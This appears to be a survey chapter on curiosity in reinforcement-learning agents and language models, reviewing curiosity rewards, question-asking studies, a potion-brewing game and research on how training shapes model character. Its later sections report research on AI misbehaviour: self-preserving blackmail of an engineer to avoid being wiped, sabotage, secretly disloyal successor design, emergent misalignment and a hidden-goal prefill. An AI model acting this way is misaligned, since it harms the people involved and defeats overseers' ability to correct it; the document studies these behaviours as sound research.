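To show how a curiosity reward can fail, the researchers built a nine-room maze with a separate reward for reaching the farthest room. Agents without curiosity never reached that room, but curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the room reliably.

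The method that dealt with leaves doesn't solve this problem, because the agent itself changes the channel, which makes the picture relevant to its actions. If there are ten equally likely channels, even an agent that understood the television perfectly would guess the next one wrong nine times out of ten. These agents also had a goal to draw them away from the television, and an agent rewarded only for prediction error would have had less reason to leave.

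### Comparing curiosity rewards in different worlds

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), compared six rewards across many simulated worlds. Most had 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had a room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions often had random results. Three of the rewards were

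novelty = −log p(s′)

surprise = −log P(s′ | s, a)

information gain = the change in the agent's estimate of P

Here p(s′) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in the new state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is its estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The researchers measured the change in P the same way de Boer and colleagues measured information gain for infants.

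Suppose an action in the random room leads to one of two places with equal probability. Even after the agent has learned this, every attempt brings −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of surprise, while an action with a predictable result brings none. The information gain shrinks towards zero because the agent's estimate of the probabilities hardly changes. In worlds with several kinds of room, agents rewarded for surprise ended up spending much of their time in the random room. Agents rewarded for novelty divided their time almost evenly among all the states. Those rewarded for information gain explored well, then moved more and more randomly as they ran out of things to learn.

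These agents used the same learning method in the same worlds, so the large differences in their behavior came from their rewards. Designers can therefore give an agent a drive to explore by choosing its reward, and the reward formula determines the kind of drive.

The effects of each reward also depended on the world. In one set of worlds, many connections led back to a single state that was hard to leave. Agents rewarded for novelty were among the best at finding all the other states when those states formed a straight line, but among the worst when they branched like a tree, because the agents often missed parallel branches. Across 135 further kinds of world, information gain was usually best for finding every state and learning how the world worked, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. An equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures.

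Gruaz and colleagues gave their agents perfect memory and efficient planning. The rankings seem likely to change for more limited learners, since the evolved reward for variety in the worm experiment was useful mainly because the agent couldn't remember where it had been.

### What human curiosity has that a bonus lacks

All of these rewards encourage an agent to return to the situations in which it received them. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) argues that curiosity about a particular question doesn't work this way. A reader who wonders what made a dark splash on a wall in a novel wants to reach the page that explains it. Once they learn that it was soup, they have no reason to reread that page.

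In their longer survey, Ady and colleagues identify five properties of this kind of curiosity. One is that it is directed, meaning a curious person acts to find a particular missing fact. In one experiment, more people used the stairs when researchers put a trivia question beside a lift with a note saying the answer was in the stairwell. Another is that curiosity stops when it is satisfied. Surprisingly little direct evidence supports this, but in one study people who had seen a blurred picture reported less curiosity if they were then shown the clear version.

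People choose to make themselves curious, for example by buying mystery novels. Their curiosity about a particular question can end when something distracts them. In one experiment, people who had failed to solve a puzzle made less effort to get the solution if it was offered 24 hours later. Curiosity tends to build on what a person already knows, so over the years it can produce a coherent body of knowledge.

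A reward for learning progress has something like the second property, since the puzzle in the earlier example stopped producing reward once the agent had learned what it could. But the reward faded over repeated looks, whereas a single answer can settle a person's question. The agent also couldn't identify what it didn't know, so it couldn't plan how to find out.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of the properties: directedness, stopping when satisfied, and seeking out things that make it curious. It lives on an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever the agent reaches the centre, the program picks a target near the top and gives the agent temporary value estimates that lead straight there, then erases them when it arrives. A change to the usual learning rule leaves a lasting value on the place where the agent became curious. After 5,000 steps, the centre had the highest lasting value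 and the targets had very little, so the agent kept returning to the centre.

This shows that an agent can behave in these ways without any reward from its environment. But Ady and colleagues specified by hand where the agent would become curious and what would satisfy it. They did not try to make the agent notice a gap in its knowledge or work out what would fill it, which may be the hardest part of human curiosity to reproduce.

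### The problem of camping on a toy

Researchers are still looking for a curiosity reward that keeps an agent exploring usefully. In the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Belikov says that rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from being drawn to noise, but that all rewards based on information can leave it "camping on a toy". For example, an agent rewarded for controlling its surroundings might spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings.

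Even information gain can have this problem if it measures what the agent learns about the current state of the world. Each time the agent throws a fair die, it learns which of six numbers came up and gains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information, however many times it has thrown the die before. Gruaz and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only changes in the agent's beliefs about how its world worked. Those beliefs settle once the agent knows that the die is fair.

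Belikov thinks changing the agent probably can't solve the problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. People who love video games eventually have to stop and eat. In the proposed world of predators and prey, every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move more weakly and less predictably. Food would restore its energy but give no direct reward. An agent rewarded for control would then have a reason to leave its toy and look for food, because hunger would reduce its control.

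The experiments are still proposals, and the method might not work for every reward. An agent rewarded for surprise could prefer to be exhausted, because its own movements would then be harder to predict. Belikov plans to include a noisy television in the tests. Hunger could also draw an agent away from a toy without satisfying its interest, so the agent might go straight back to the toy after eating. A person who puts down a mystery novel for dinner may also go back to it, but only until they learn the solution.

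## Tests of curiosity in language models

A language model might seem curious even if it was never rewarded for curiosity. It might talk like a curious person because it learned from human text. It might also choose as a curious person would, for example by trying something unfamiliar instead of repeating an easy success. Or it might contain a mechanism that selects actions for what the model would learn from them. Researchers have looked for all three, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

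### The questions that models ask

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, collected questions about 16 topics that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They then prompted six language models to take the role of a person from each country, write questions on the same topics, and rank the topics by how curious people there would be about them.

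The models' questions were more open-ended than the human ones, which were more ambiguous and linked ideas more closely. On family and relationships, for example, a Canadian asked, "Why are children these days not playing together outdoors?" In the role of a Canadian, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, generated a question about the complexities of blended families. The models' questions also varied less between countries than people's did. Their style was closest to that of questions from Western countries and furthest from that of questions from East Asia.

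The models were worse at matching the topics people asked about. On a scale from −1 (the reverse ranking of topics) to 1 (the same ranking), Llama 3 8B scored 0.17 and the other five models scored below zero. GPT-5 also differed most from people in style, so the more capable models were not more humanlike.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Someone who posts a question on a website usually wants the answer, while the models wrote sample questions when prompted. The number of questions on a topic also depends on who uses the website, and the non-English questions were machine-translated.

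Borah and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B on questions from Brazil, Britain and the Philippines. This narrowed the gap between the model and people by up to half. The best results came from Reddit questions, each preceded by a remark that might have prompted it. Training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged also helped. The match with people's choice of topics rose from 0.26 with instructions alone to 0.43 after fine-tuning.

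Another test used 70 remarks that invite a question, such as one about a guest who walks straight into someone's kitchen. The instructions told the model to be a "CURIOUS agent" but didn't tell it to ask anything. The version with added weights asked a question 75% of the time, and a version with all its weights retrained did so 20% of the time. The original model never asked one, even when it professed curiosity. In response to a remark that football matches in Brazil have unique social rituals, it wrote that "as a curious agent" it was "intrigued by" these practices, then described them.

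Asking questions also raised the models' scores on three tests of cultural knowledge, at best from 48% to 56%. But a model also answered the questions, so they brought in no outside information. The improvement probably came from thinking longer about the problem. In *CuriousTogether*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) similarly told groups of small models to question one another, and the groups did better on seven of eight tasks. The researchers describe this curiosity as a prompting technique, not a humanlike trait.

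Models may behave differently in ordinary conversation, where nobody has told them to be curious. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, examined the assistant's questions in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it explored missing knowledge, causes, assumptions, alternatives, other people's viewpoints or imagined changes. "What assumptions are you making?" would count, unlike "Would you like me to continue?" GPT-5 mini sorted the questions and agreed with human judges about 92% of the time on whether a question was curious.

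Only 17% to 28% of the questions qualified, depending on the collection. The rate was in the same range in a collection where people had written the assistant's replies. A low rate may therefore be due more to the role of an assistant than to who or what fills it. The conversations also involved mostly older models, such as GPT-4 and Vicuna.

In the three collections with real models, users' next messages were about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to show curiosity after a model asked a curious question than after other questions. Borah and colleagues compared questions from the same family of models on broadly the same topic, but users who were already interested may have prompted the models to ask more curious questions. When the researchers followed conversations for five turns, the difference was reversed for the first three. In a separate study, 50 people compared possible replies.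 They usually preferred a direct answer but more often said that the curious question made them want to keep thinking about the topic.

These results concern the user's curiosity more than the model's. A good teacher may ask a student "What assumptions are you making?" while already knowing the answer.

### A game in which players choose what to learn

A model's behavior when nobody sets it a goal is better evidence of curiosity than the questions it can write. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior with a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and tries to make it by choosing ingredients in the right order. A random guess succeeds one time in 12 for potions with two ingredients and one time in 24 for those with four. Some recipes build on others,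 so learning one can help with another.

After a short practice with assigned potions, players had 144 turns in which they could attempt whatever they liked. They then took a test in which they had to make each potion four times, along with two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. The 175 human players earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know about the test beforehand, so Molinaro and colleagues regard the players' efforts to learn as largely intrinsically motivated.

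Five models each played a text version of the game 50 times, with a record of the play so far in their input. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on the results of psychology experiments. The table gives average scores as proportions, except in the last column.

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct at the test | Correct on new potions | Chose the same potion again | Variety of choices |
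|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

The last column is the entropy of the player's choices,

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who divides the turns equally among all six scores ln 6, or about 1.79.

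GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning but much worse on the test. They usually found one recipe that worked, most often a short one, and kept using it. Someone who knew one of the six recipes and guessed the rest would score between 0.20 and 0.24 on the test, and GPT-5 scored 0.22.

Molinaro and colleagues compare repeating a known recipe to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to get positive feedback. The comparison may be a little harsh, since repetition is sensible for a player who thinks the aim is to brew as many potions as possible. But people could have done the same, and most went on to learn other recipes.

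People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. Many also tried ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen, so they had to remember only how far they had got. People did this about 13 times each on average, and no model averaged as many as four. The models could see everything they had already tried, so they might not have needed this strategy. But they didn't start using it when Molinaro and colleagues cut the record of past attempts down to the most recent turns.

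Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like the human players. It repeated potions and favoured easy ones about as often as they did, and it sometimes rehearsed the recipes in turn. But its runs were much more alike than the human players were, with a standard deviation in test scores of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for people. On all the measures combined, every model's runs were further from the nearest human player than human players were from one another.

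Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly picked the first potion on the list and failed to make it. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the hidden structure, its success while learning rose from 0.07 to 0.45, but it still chose the same goal again 96% of the time. The cover story therefore affected its skill much more than its tendency to stick to one goal.

GPT-5 had used very little reasoning in the main experiment, so Molinaro and colleagues also asked three of the models to think through each choice step by step. GPT-5 then succeeded more often while learning, on 99% of its turns, but it still chose the same potion again 98% of the time and scored only 0.32 on the test. Qwen3 explored more, and its test score doubled to 0.38. Gemini learned every recipe in every run and repeated its choices less often than people did.

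Telling the models to act like people didn't help much either. The researchers described the original experiment to the models and told them they were university students taking part in it. GPT-5 hardly changed. Gemini cycled through all six potions about ten times per game on average, while people did so about twice.

The text version might have put the models at a disadvantage, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 play on the same kind of screen as people. It scored 0.27 while learning and 0.18 at the test, and often repeated the same potion and ingredients even after they had failed. Most models also differed from people in a second game, which tested how long players stick with a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

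Newer models have since superseded all of these, including GPT-5.4, and might play quite differently. But the results show that a language model can be very good at reaching a goal and still do little to learn about the alternatives. Gemini's results also show that a language model can go on to learn all the recipes without being told to.

### Agents that ignore a discovery and agents with nothing to do

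Two other experiments from 2026 tested language model agents. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In everyday digital tasks, such as managing email, a help page mentioned a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw this page in 97.5% of its attempts and used the command in 0.5% of them. In command-line tasks, the three models tested found a file with the solution in about 80% of attempts, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

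Opening the file takes almost no effort and could save a great deal of work, so even an agent that cared only about the task should have looked. When agents ignored the solution, their written reasoning didn't mention it at all, and they readily used a solution when the researchers put it in their instructions. Both findings make it less likely that the agents suspected a trap or thought that looking would be cheating.

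Several changes made agents more likely to look. More reasoning raised the share of command-line attempts in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution from 11% to 37%. Removing a special file-editing tool roughly doubled the rate in software tasks, perhaps because agents then had to examine their surroundings more. Fine-tuning agents on a narrow range of tasks made them less likely to look.

Engländer and colleagues think this happens because training examples rarely contain surprises. A model that sees only successful plans learns to fetch the information each plan needs, and gets no practice in noticing anything else. They tried three kinds of training to fix this, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task, but none worked. Soares expected any highly capable AI to notice surprises and investigate them until it could explain them. These agents could do much useful work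 without that habit, although they failed many of their tasks.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. The researchers left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task and no score. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared each agent's context, the text a model uses to produce its next words, but the agent kept its notes.

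The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures in cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Some also ran experiments. One agent tested whether a block thrown mid-jump would inherit the agent's upward speed. It threw blocks from the ground and from the air with the same settings, compared their heights, and recorded that jumping made them go much higher. Another agent spent most of its time making pictures and never climbed onto a raised platform.

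When Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents goals such as building a tall tower, the agents generally did better than ones that had never been on the island. Deleting a technique from an agent's notes made the agent worse at the task that needed that technique, and deleting a false belief made the agent better.

However, a file in each agent's starting instructions described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. These thirteen runs therefore show how well a capable model can act as a curious character when its instructions describe one, but they are much weaker evidence that the model would explore like this by default.

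The two experiments used different models, so their results don't conflict. They suggest that an agent's situation strongly affects whether it explores. An agent with a job to finish may come across the answer and not use it, while one with free time and a description of itself as curious may spend an hour studying how blocks fly. Neither experiment shows that curiosity is stable across many situations, as a disposition is supposed to be.

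### Whether language model agents investigate

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's language model agents don't explore out of curiosity, and that they sample when they should be investigating. Schmidhuber, who introduced the reward for learning progress, is a co-author. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Software can sample more varied answers from those probabilities, search through several lines of reasoning, or add documents to the context, but none of this changes how the model turns a context into predictions.

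They would call an agent curious only if it meets the first four of these conditions, and they add the fifth for open-ended work:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.
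5. It decides for itself what is worth investigating.

One example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that only samples would generate many hypotheses, test them in no particular order and add each failure to its context. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and run the experiment that would best distinguish them. It would then revise its hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment.

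Suppose the material cracks either because it is impure or because it cooled too fast, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent then has 1 bit of uncertainty about the cause. It would learn nothing by repeating the original procedure, because both explanations predict another crack. It could instead purify a sample first, which it expects to crack 10% of the time if impurity is the cause and 90% of the time if fast cooling is. That experiment would remove about 0.53 bits on average, so a curious agent would choose it.

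The conditions exclude several methods that their inventors describe as curious. Some reward a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability, which encourages varied answers but involves no prediction about the outside world. Others store notes on past failures but don't choose actions to gain information. Amayuelas and colleagues think a few existing systems meet the first four conditions. One of them, WorldLLM, keeps a written set of hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in, and seeks out situations that the hypotheses predict badly, all without changing the language model's weights.

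The best reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a system can learn even if its weights are fixed. A program that tallies coin tosses will predict a biased coin better after a hundred tosses than after two, although nobody has changed the program. Language models do something similar when they use examples in their context to improve later answers, which researchers call in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may improve an agent's predictions as it observes more. They object that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the agent loses what it has learned when the context is gone.

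The agents on the island are a partial answer to the objection about memory. Their contexts disappeared every hour, but they kept what they had written, which affected what they could do later. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an agent's predictions should stay accurate after a reset that preserves its notes and get worse after one that erases them.

It is harder to show that an agent acts in order to learn. The agent that compared throws from the ground and the air seems to have chosen them to learn from the results. In a stricter test, researchers would offer actions that are equally useful for a task and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one. They would then disable the internal signal thought to cause the preference and check that the preference disappeared. With an ordinary language model, they would first have to find that signal in its weights.

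Amayuelas and colleagues concede that when the relevant process may be hidden inside a model, one can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. The evidence supports this conclusion better than their stronger main claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

Designers could also build a mechanism for curiosity out of in-context learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, started with a network that had already learned to predict what happens in many simulated environments. They kept its weights fixed and trained a second network to choose actions. One of the rewards they studied for an observation s was

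r = log ρ(later observations | history) − log ρ(later observations | history without s)

Here ρ is the probability the predicting network gives. The reward is positive if seeing s helps the network predict what comes later. For example, if s raises the probability of the later observations from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The network makes both predictions without retraining, which avoids most of the computation needed to measure learning progress.

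However, an observation can help with prediction without teaching the agent how the world works. Seeing a ball at the top of a staircase helps someone predict where it will be a moment later, even if they already know exactly how balls fall. Elmoznino and colleagues proved more generally that if events can be partly random and depend on what came before, no reward calculated from a limited number of the network's predictions will always equal the information gained about how the environment works.

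The method does work when the result of each action doesn't depend on the situation left by the previous one, as when a scientist chooses which of many separate measurements to make. In that case the reward approaches the true information gain over a long series of actions, and the trained agents explored very well. In-context learning can therefore supply an important part of a curious agent. But people designed the reward that made these agents seek information, and the predicting network was not a general language model, so the result doesn't show that pretraining on human text produces a drive to seek information.

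### Motive and feeling

If a current model learned all six recipes in the potion game, its choices would not show why it did so. It might value knowing the recipes. It might suspect a test, because its training data include descriptions of many psychology experiments with surprises at the end. Or it might be reproducing what human players usually do.

To test whether a model seeks information only because it is useful, researchers could offer it information that it can't use, as they have with pigeons and monkeys, and see how much of something else it would give up to get it. The results would be harder to interpret than those from animals, because a language model has learned from many stories about people who gave up a lot to satisfy their curiosity. It might do the same because it is playing a character who would. Experiments that change a model's training, for example to give it a curious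 character, can give better evidence of where such behaviour comes from.

Choices are even weaker evidence of feeling. Cloos and colleagues say that their criteria for play leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything, and the study of questions in conversation likewise makes no claim about a model's inner state. A model's own report isn't much help either. For example, Llama 3 8B generated a statement that it was intrigued by Brazilian football but no questions about it.

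## Experiments on where a language model's dispositions come from

Watching a finished model can show what it tends to do, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of how the model is made, keep the rest the same and compare the results. That part might be the text the model learns from, the post-training that makes it an assistant, its starting weights or its architecture. Most of the evidence concerns text and post-training, and hardly anyone has varied architecture alone.

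Most of these experiments measured whether a model would deceive people or resist a shutdown, because developers worry more about those tendencies than about curiosity. Few measured curiosity, but the results are still relevant to it, since a language model would presumably acquire a curious character in the same ways as an honest or malicious one.

### Characters learned from human text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a theory of where an assistant's character comes from. A network that predicts text has to predict what people in the text will do. In one of their example stories, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Continuing the story well takes some grasp of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining on human text therefore teaches a network to simulate a huge number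 of personas. On this theory, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues note that many others had suggested the idea before them.

The theory makes predictions about training. If training rewards reply y to prompt x, one should ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form, training works like updating a probability:

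P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as 99% likely to be an honest programmer and 1% likely to be a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, an honest programmer leaves a security hole in it 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with a security hole, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

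In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They also trained a copy on similar insecure code, but with requests explaining that the user needed it for a computer security class. That copy didn't become malicious in general. The insecure code can't have caused the change by itself, so the difference must come from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

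Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who looked for the change inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after this kind of training. The model behaved worse when they artificially strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour seems to have brought out a kind of character that the network had already learned in pretraining.

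Some human-like behaviour appears without any obvious reward for it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why humans crave sugar, it writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. Models can also take on the character of fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover.

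This evidence varies in strength. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray its character, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute by observation, because human-like behaviour can be attributed to the character and strange behaviour to a poor portrayal of it. Experiments in which altering a persona pattern inside the network changes the model's behaviour are more convincing. However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may find patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones.

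If the theory is broadly right, a language model could behave like a curious person without anything like a human brain's reward system. Pretraining on human text may give it a working imitation of some of the inborn mechanisms that Yudkowsky thought a machine would lack.

### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict what the whole system will do. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only while that serves them. People often picture this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The opposite possibility is that the network runs the Assistant much as a computer's operating system runs a program, without any aims of its own.

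There are also possibilities in between. Suppose post-training rewards a model for being knowledgeable, but also for denying that it knows anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a character who lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case no character is lying, but the system still deceives the user. A simple mechanism for choosing between characters could similarly serve other goals, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters had that goal.

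One experiment tested whether a model's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promised to assign one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to like, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model also tended to write the result that assigned its preferred task when the researchers used other tasks and swapped heads with tails. Before post-training, the same network gave each result a probability of about 50%.

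Post-training therefore affected more than what the Assistant says. The network may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other voices it produces. However, post-trained models mostly behave like pretrained ones outside conversations, which is evidence against a hidden agent that is always pursuing its own plans. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file.

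Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona, since AlphaZero learned to win at chess without reading any human text. Marks and colleagues think post-training usually adapts an existing character because that is easier than building a new agent. They expect this to become less certain as developers do more reinforcement learning. If such training gave a model a habit of seeking information, the habit might not resemble any human character's curiosity.

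### Changing what a model reads about AI

The Assistant is an AI, so the persona selection model predicts that training text about AI will affect how the Assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch. All four had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion weights, and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text that differed only in the material about AI.

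One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to find documents about AI and replaced them with other documents, which affected about 9% of the pretraining text. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. These synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

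The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers intended. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

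| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices by far the most, and the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Removing text about AI helped much less. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and explained why it wouldn't take it, while the model trained without text about AI had hardly encountered such decisions. Documents about badly behaved AI increased misaligned choices only slightly on one set of questions and not at all on the other.

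All four models then received the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. So the effect of pretraining persisted, at least after this fairly simple post-training. But the model that had read more about badly behaved AI now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. So we can't assume that a model simply imitates whatever it has read most about.

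The timing of the documents about well-behaved AI mattered less than a comparison with childhood might suggest. In another experiment, the researchers added them only during the last 1% of training before post-training. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout.

This is one of the clearest experiments on the influence of text, because the architecture and the main training procedure stayed the same. However, each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat it with different random seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it might explain a rise from 45% to 51%. Choosing between two written answers also measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. The model may act differently when it has real tools and a long task.

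The experiment also varied only the text about AI. All four models were trained on vast amounts of text about people, including curious people, and nobody can remove that text and still get a normal language model. Tice and colleagues therefore show that text can change a model's dispositions, but they don't show what dispositions a model would have without human characters to learn from.

### Training a character on purpose

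Developers also shape an assistant's character after pretraining. In *Claude's Character* (June 2024), Anthropic said Claude 3 was its first model to receive "character training", which aimed to give it traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. The researchers described the traits they wanted, and Claude wrote user messages relevant to those traits. It was then shown the traits, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, and used those scores to train Claude. Claude produced all the training data, though people chose and adjusted the traits.

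Schmidhuber had to define curiosity as a number his agents could calculate, but Anthropic could use the ordinary word because pretraining on human text had already taught Claude how curious people write. Post-training then made curiosity part of the Assistant.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Curiosity is again among the traits, along with calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. The constitution describes Claude in terms people normally use for one another, such as virtue and wisdom, because Anthropic expects Claude to use human concepts by default, having learned from human text, and thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable in an AI. But it presents Claude as a new kind of entity that need not see itself as a human or as a robot from fiction. Marks and colleagues think the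 constitution is partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for the Assistant to draw on, since few stories feature an AI that is comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory.

If a Claude model writes that it finds a problem fascinating, one likely reason is that Anthropic trained it to be a character who would say this, so the statement is poor evidence that intelligence leads to curiosity. Sounding curious also doesn't guarantee curious choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rarely switched to a different potion in the potion game.

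### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's most detailed experiments on changing Claude's character concern blackmail. In one fictional scenario, an AI learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4 models, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*.

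Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. The third explanation, which they favour, is that safety training didn't cover situations like this, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The weights and the situation were the same, so the model's behaviour depended partly on which character it was playing.

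The researchers then tried different kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new replies using temporary instructions that encouraged careful thought about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these replies, but was more likely to discuss its values. Training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

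The persona selection model offers a natural explanation. An assistant that simply does its work might be honest, or might not have noticed the chance to cheat. It reveals more about its character if it considers cheating and explains why it won't. The replies may also have differed in other ways, such as length, but the results were similar when the researchers gave several of the models exactly 8,000 examples each.

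Next, Kutasov and colleagues used examples that resembled the test even less. In these, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma and never had to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this material worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

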